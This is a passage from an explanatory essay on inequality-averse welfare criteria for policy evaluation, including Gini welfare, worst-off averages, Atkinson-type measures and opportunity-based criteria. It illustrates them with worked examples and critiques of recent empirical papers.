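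The ranges don't allow for sampling error, and the comparison group for the high-minimum states has fewer than 5,000 people in each year. The results for the very lowest paid are also hard to believe. In the high-minimum states, the average wage of the bottom 1% was $3.63 in 2015, and the method attributes at least $1.59 of it to the policy. Wages so far below the legal minimum probably reflect unemployment, exempt jobs and misreporting, and a modest rise in the minimum is unlikely to affect these so much. Hourly wages also leave out changes in hours, prices and profits.

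### Comparing national incomes

Sen's *Real National Income* (1976) used μ(1 − G), mean income times one minus the Gini coefficient, to compare countries. National income adds up goods at their prices, so a loaf of bread counts the same whoever eats it. Sen treated a loaf for a poor person and a loaf for a rich person as different goods, and weighted each by the consumer's rank as well as by its price. With equally spaced rank weights, the weighted total per head in a large country becomes μ(1 − G).

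A country with a mean income of $40,000 and a Gini coefficient of 0.40 scores $24,000, below a country with $36,000 and 0.30, which scores $25,200. The formula also adjusts growth rates. A rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.40 to 0.41 cancels 1.7% growth in the mean.

Gini coefficients usually come from household surveys, while GDP includes company profits and government services that surveys largely miss. Multiplying GDP per head by 1 − G, with G taken from a survey, therefore assumes that the income the survey misses is distributed as unequally as the income it records.

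In the early 1990s, the United Nations Development Programme used 1 − G to adjust the income part of its Human Development Index. Its current Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, introduced in 2010, uses an Atkinson measure. It multiplies each of the health, education and income parts by the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. This reduces the income part by 22% in A and 13% in B, whereas using the Gini coefficient would reduce it by 27% and 28%.

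The World Bank's Prosperity Gap is also additive. It is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach $28 a day. If the incomes in A and B were in dollars a day, the gap would be 1.27 in A and 0.91 in B. Both official measures therefore rank B above A, unlike Gini welfare.

The additive measures have the advantage of subgroup consistency, which Gini welfare lacks. But a single income of zero makes the geometric mean zero and the Prosperity Gap infinite, so statisticians have to replace very low incomes before calculating either. Gini welfare needs no such adjustment.

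### The average of the worst off

A policymaker concerned about poverty could ignore everyone above a certain rank. Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, propose choosing the policy with the highest average outcome among the worst-off fraction α. This average is the height of the generalized Lorenz curve at α, divided by α:

$$M_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Q(p)\,dp$$

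The criterion equals the mean when α = 1 and approaches the lowest outcome as α approaches 0. B scores higher than A for any α below 0.48 and lower for any α between 0.48 and 1.

Gini welfare is a weighted average of these averages:

$$W = 2\int_0^1 \alpha\,M_\alpha\,d\alpha$$

Gini welfare is a weighted average of the mean incomes of the poorest fraction p of the population, taken over all p, with weights proportional to p. Fractions larger than one half have three quarters of the total weight, which helps explain why Gini welfare is less focused on the poor than people commonly think.

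A Pigou–Dalton transfer between two people on the same side of the cutoff does not change the worst-off average. With α = 1/2 in a society of ten, the score stays the same if the fifth poorest person transfers income to the poorest, or if any of the richest five gain. Such changes never count as harmful under this criterion, but it gives a government no reason to pursue them.

M_α is also useful when the people in a study may differ from those a policy will eventually reach. It is the lowest possible mean for a subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the study population, so maximising it protects against the worst such mismatch.

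Fan and colleagues applied the criterion to the American job-training experiment that Kitagawa and Tetenov used. The table shows earnings over 30 months under three linear rules.

| Rule that maximises | Average of the worst-off quarter | Average of the worst-off half | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst-off 25% | $531 | $3,331 | $15,773 |
| Average of the worst-off 30% | $525 | $3,485 | $16,093 |
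| Mean | $453 | $3,460 | $16,673 |

Fan and colleagues stress that switching from the first rule to the last lowers the earnings of the worst-off quarter by about 15%, while the opposite switch lowers the mean by only 5.4%. They conclude that policymakers who want more equality should target a small fraction.

In dollars, the case for the first rule looks much weaker. Compared with the mean-maximising rule, it raises the average of the bottom quarter by $78 and lowers the average of the other three quarters by about $1,230. Together, those three quarters lose about $47 for every dollar the bottom quarter gains. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that Gini welfare is about $350 lower under the first rule. Someone who gives absolute priority to the bottom quarter could still prefer the first rule, but the gain is uncertain because the two averages for that quarter have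 standard errors of $47 and $41.

The cutoff also matters a great deal. Targeting the bottom 30% instead of the bottom 25% costs the worst-off quarter $6 and raises the mean by $320. Either cutoff would be hard to defend over the other in advance. One possible safeguard, which Fan and colleagues leave for future work, is to consider only policies that leave no rank worse off than it would be without them.

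### Quantile targets and Atkinson-type welfare

A government might instead set a target for one quantile, such as median income. This is easy to explain, and extreme incomes don't affect it. But it depends on income at only one rank and can favour the opposite of a Pigou–Dalton transfer. For example, taking 10 from the poorest person in B and giving it to the middle person raises the median from 30 to 40.

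Quantiles can also fall when incomes are evened out. Suppose three people have incomes of (0, 10, 10) under one policy and (10, 0, 10) under another. The median is 10 in both. If each person instead received the average of their two incomes, the distribution would be (5, 5, 10), which is more equal and has the same mean. The median would fall to 5, while Gini welfare would rise from 4.4 to 5.6.

Atkinson-type welfare avoids both problems. A common version averages the following function, where a higher θ means more aversion to inequality:

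$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta} \;\text{ for } \theta \ne 1, \qquad u(x) = \log x \;\text{ for } \theta = 1$$

With θ = 1, a gain of 1% counts equally whoever receives it, so an extra dollar counts ten times as much when it goes to someone with a tenth of the income. This version violates comonotone additivity, the axiom under which changing everyone's income by the same amount leaves rankings unchanged. Giving 10 to everyone in A raises its Gini welfare by exactly 10 but its representative income under logarithmic utility by 12.7, because the poorest person's income doubles.

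| Criterion | A | B | Ranked first | Principle it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini welfare | 29.33 | 28.89 | A | Independence |
| Average of the worst-off third | 10 | 20 | B | Strict approval of all Pigou–Dalton transfers |
| Average of the worst-off half | 24 | 23.33 | A | Strict approval of all Pigou–Dalton transfers |
| Median | 52 | 30 | A | Agreement with second-order dominance |
| Geometric mean (θ = 1) | 31.1 | 34.8 | B | Comonotone additivity |

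For money, the geometric mean's violation of comonotone additivity seems the easiest to accept, because few people would insist that a gift of 10 to everyone does equal good whether they start out destitute or comfortable. Comonotone additivity is more attractive for outcomes such as years of life, where an extra unit need not matter less to those who already have more.

### Risk-averse welfare from predicted outcomes

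Sometimes researchers can't learn the distribution of individual outcomes from the data. If people choose whether to go to college, for example, graduates may differ from others in ways that researchers can't observe. An instrument, something that affects wages only by changing that choice, can help researchers estimate the average gain for people with given characteristics, but generally not how outcomes vary among them.

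Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, therefore replace each person's outcome with the average predicted from their characteristics, and apply an inequality-averse criterion to the predictions. Their main class of criteria meets four conditions:

- The score never falls when outcomes rise.
- Adding an amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the score.
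- Multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the score by it.
- Averaging two policies person by person scores at least as well as the average of their scores.

Gini welfare and the worst-off average meet all four conditions. Quantiles fail the last, as the three-person example shows, and the geometric mean fails the second.

Predictions leave out the inequality among people with the same characteristics, so they make a distribution look better than it is. If the people in A with 10 and 58 have the same characteristics, each has a prediction of 34, and Gini welfare rises from 29.33 to 36. Burgh and Melo prove that a score based on predictions is never lower than the true one.

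The application uses data on 3,010 American men, with growing up near a four-year college as the instrument. The planner can send at most half of them to college and scores policies by the logarithm of hourly wages. Maximising the average of the worst-off quarter, instead of the overall average, raises that quarter's predicted wages by about 19% and lowers the overall average by about 7%. The share of Black men sent to college rises from 83% to almost 100%, while the share of other men falls from 40% to 35%. The criterion does not refer to race, but Black men have lower predicted wages without college and larger predicted gains from it.

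Burgh and Melo measure outcomes in log wages, so even the planner they call risk-neutral maximises the geometric mean of wages, which already penalises inequality. The predicted gains are also doubtful, because they rest on an estimate implying that college quadruples wages and on an instrument far weaker than researchers usually require. When Burgh and Melo ignored self-selection but kept the same welfare criterion, the best policy changed for 26% of the men, so assumptions about who gains can matter as much as the choice of criterion.

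### Inequality that circumstances predict

Predictions can also have a moral purpose. Some people object to inequality only when it comes from circumstances beyond a person's control, such as parental income or race. In *Locally Robust Policy Learning*, Joël Terschuur applies the Gini coefficient to the outcomes that such circumstances predict. If γ is a person's predicted outcome, the criterion is

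$$W_{\text{opp}} = \mu\,(1 - G(\gamma))$$

If circumstances don't predict outcomes at all, everyone has the same γ and the score equals the mean, while if they predict outcomes perfectly, the score equals ordinary Gini welfare.

This criterion depends on people's backgrounds as well as the distribution of outcomes. Suppose two of the three people in A come from poor families and the third from a rich one. The score is 36 if the person from the rich family has 52, 34 if that person has 58, and 30 if that person has 10. Transfers between people with the same background do not change the score. The score also depends on which circumstances are included in the data, since adding another can reveal inequality that previously looked like the result of choice or luck.

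Terschuur used an American survey to study how preschool affects average annual earnings between the ages of 25 and 35. The sample has 2,971 people, and the estimated average effect is $4,622, with a standard error of $1,084. The Gini coefficient is 0.392 for earnings and 0.172 for predicted earnings, or 44% as large. These estimates assume that recorded family characteristics account for all relevant differences between children who did and did not attend preschool.

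He then searched for the best rule based on parental income and the mother's education. Preschool appeared to lower later earnings for some children of highly educated mothers, so the mean-maximising rule leaves them out. This rule also maximises the opportunity criterion and, compared with no preschool, lowers the Gini coefficient of predicted earnings from 0.162 to 0.138.

Terschuur describes the agreement between the two criteria as specific to these data, and the criteria can disagree under simple rules that group different children together. But they must agree if places are unlimited and a rule may use every circumstance behind the predictions. Gini welfare never falls when a predicted outcome rises, so the best rule under either criterion gives each child the option with the higher prediction. The same argument applies to the criteria that Burgh and Melo consider. Once predictions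 replace outcomes, aversion to inequality affects the choice only when a budget or a restriction on the rules forces a trade-off between groups.

Ordinary Gini welfare led to a slightly different rule. It sends some children to preschool even though their average earnings would fall, such as those with parental income of $40,000 and a mother with 16 years of education. Levelling down, where earnings fall at every rank, would reduce Gini welfare, so the rule makes sense only if preschool raises the lower earnings among these children while reducing the higher ones by more.

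Terschuur also tried choosing the policy solely to remove the association between parents' and children's income ranks. The resulting policy assigns half the children to preschool, including some whom preschool harms, and leaves out some whom it would help. Mean earnings are $35,951, compared with $39,727 under the mean-maximising rule. Because higher incomes do not count in themselves under this criterion, it can favour a policy that leaves people at every rank worse off.

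### Reporting results when criteria disagree

Opocher examined 471 empirical papers published in American Economic Association journals between 2015 and 2025. About 70% made at least one policy recommendation. He says it is not obvious which criterion mainstream practice implicitly maximises. The theoretical literature he reviews usually scores a policy by its expected outcome. He offers software that produces a table and two figures for the policy section of a paper, to help researchers show how different recommendations would perform.

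When inequality matters, an analyst should report more than a single score, starting with the whole distribution under each policy, shown as quantile functions and generalized Lorenz curves with their margins of error. If one distribution second-order dominates the other, there is little need to debate the choice of weights.

If the curves cross, the next step is to report extended Gini welfare for several values of ν, along with the higher-ranked policy at each value and the welfare lost by choosing the other one.

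| ν | A | B | Choice | Loss from the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | Either | 0 |
| 1.5 | 34.02 | 33.14 | A | 0.88 |
| 2 | 29.33 | 28.89 | A | 0.44 |
| 3 | 22.67 | 24.44 | B | 1.78 |
| 5 | 15.56 | 21.48 | B | 5.93 |

The analyst should also give the value at which the choice changes, here about 2.24. The last column shows how much welfare a wrong choice would lose, which the rankings alone do not. Choosing B never loses more than 0.9 at any ν, while choosing A loses nearly 6 at ν = 5, and that loss approaches 10 as ν increases. A government unsure how much priority to give the poorest could therefore reasonably choose B, even if Gini welfare is its best guess at the right criterion.

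Analysts should report whether the outcome is in dollars or logarithms, whether the scores use actual or predicted outcomes, which population they cover and who pays for the policy. Changing any of these can reverse a ranking. Analysts should also fix the criteria before they see the results, because anyone free to choose ν afterwards could recommend either policy A or policy B.
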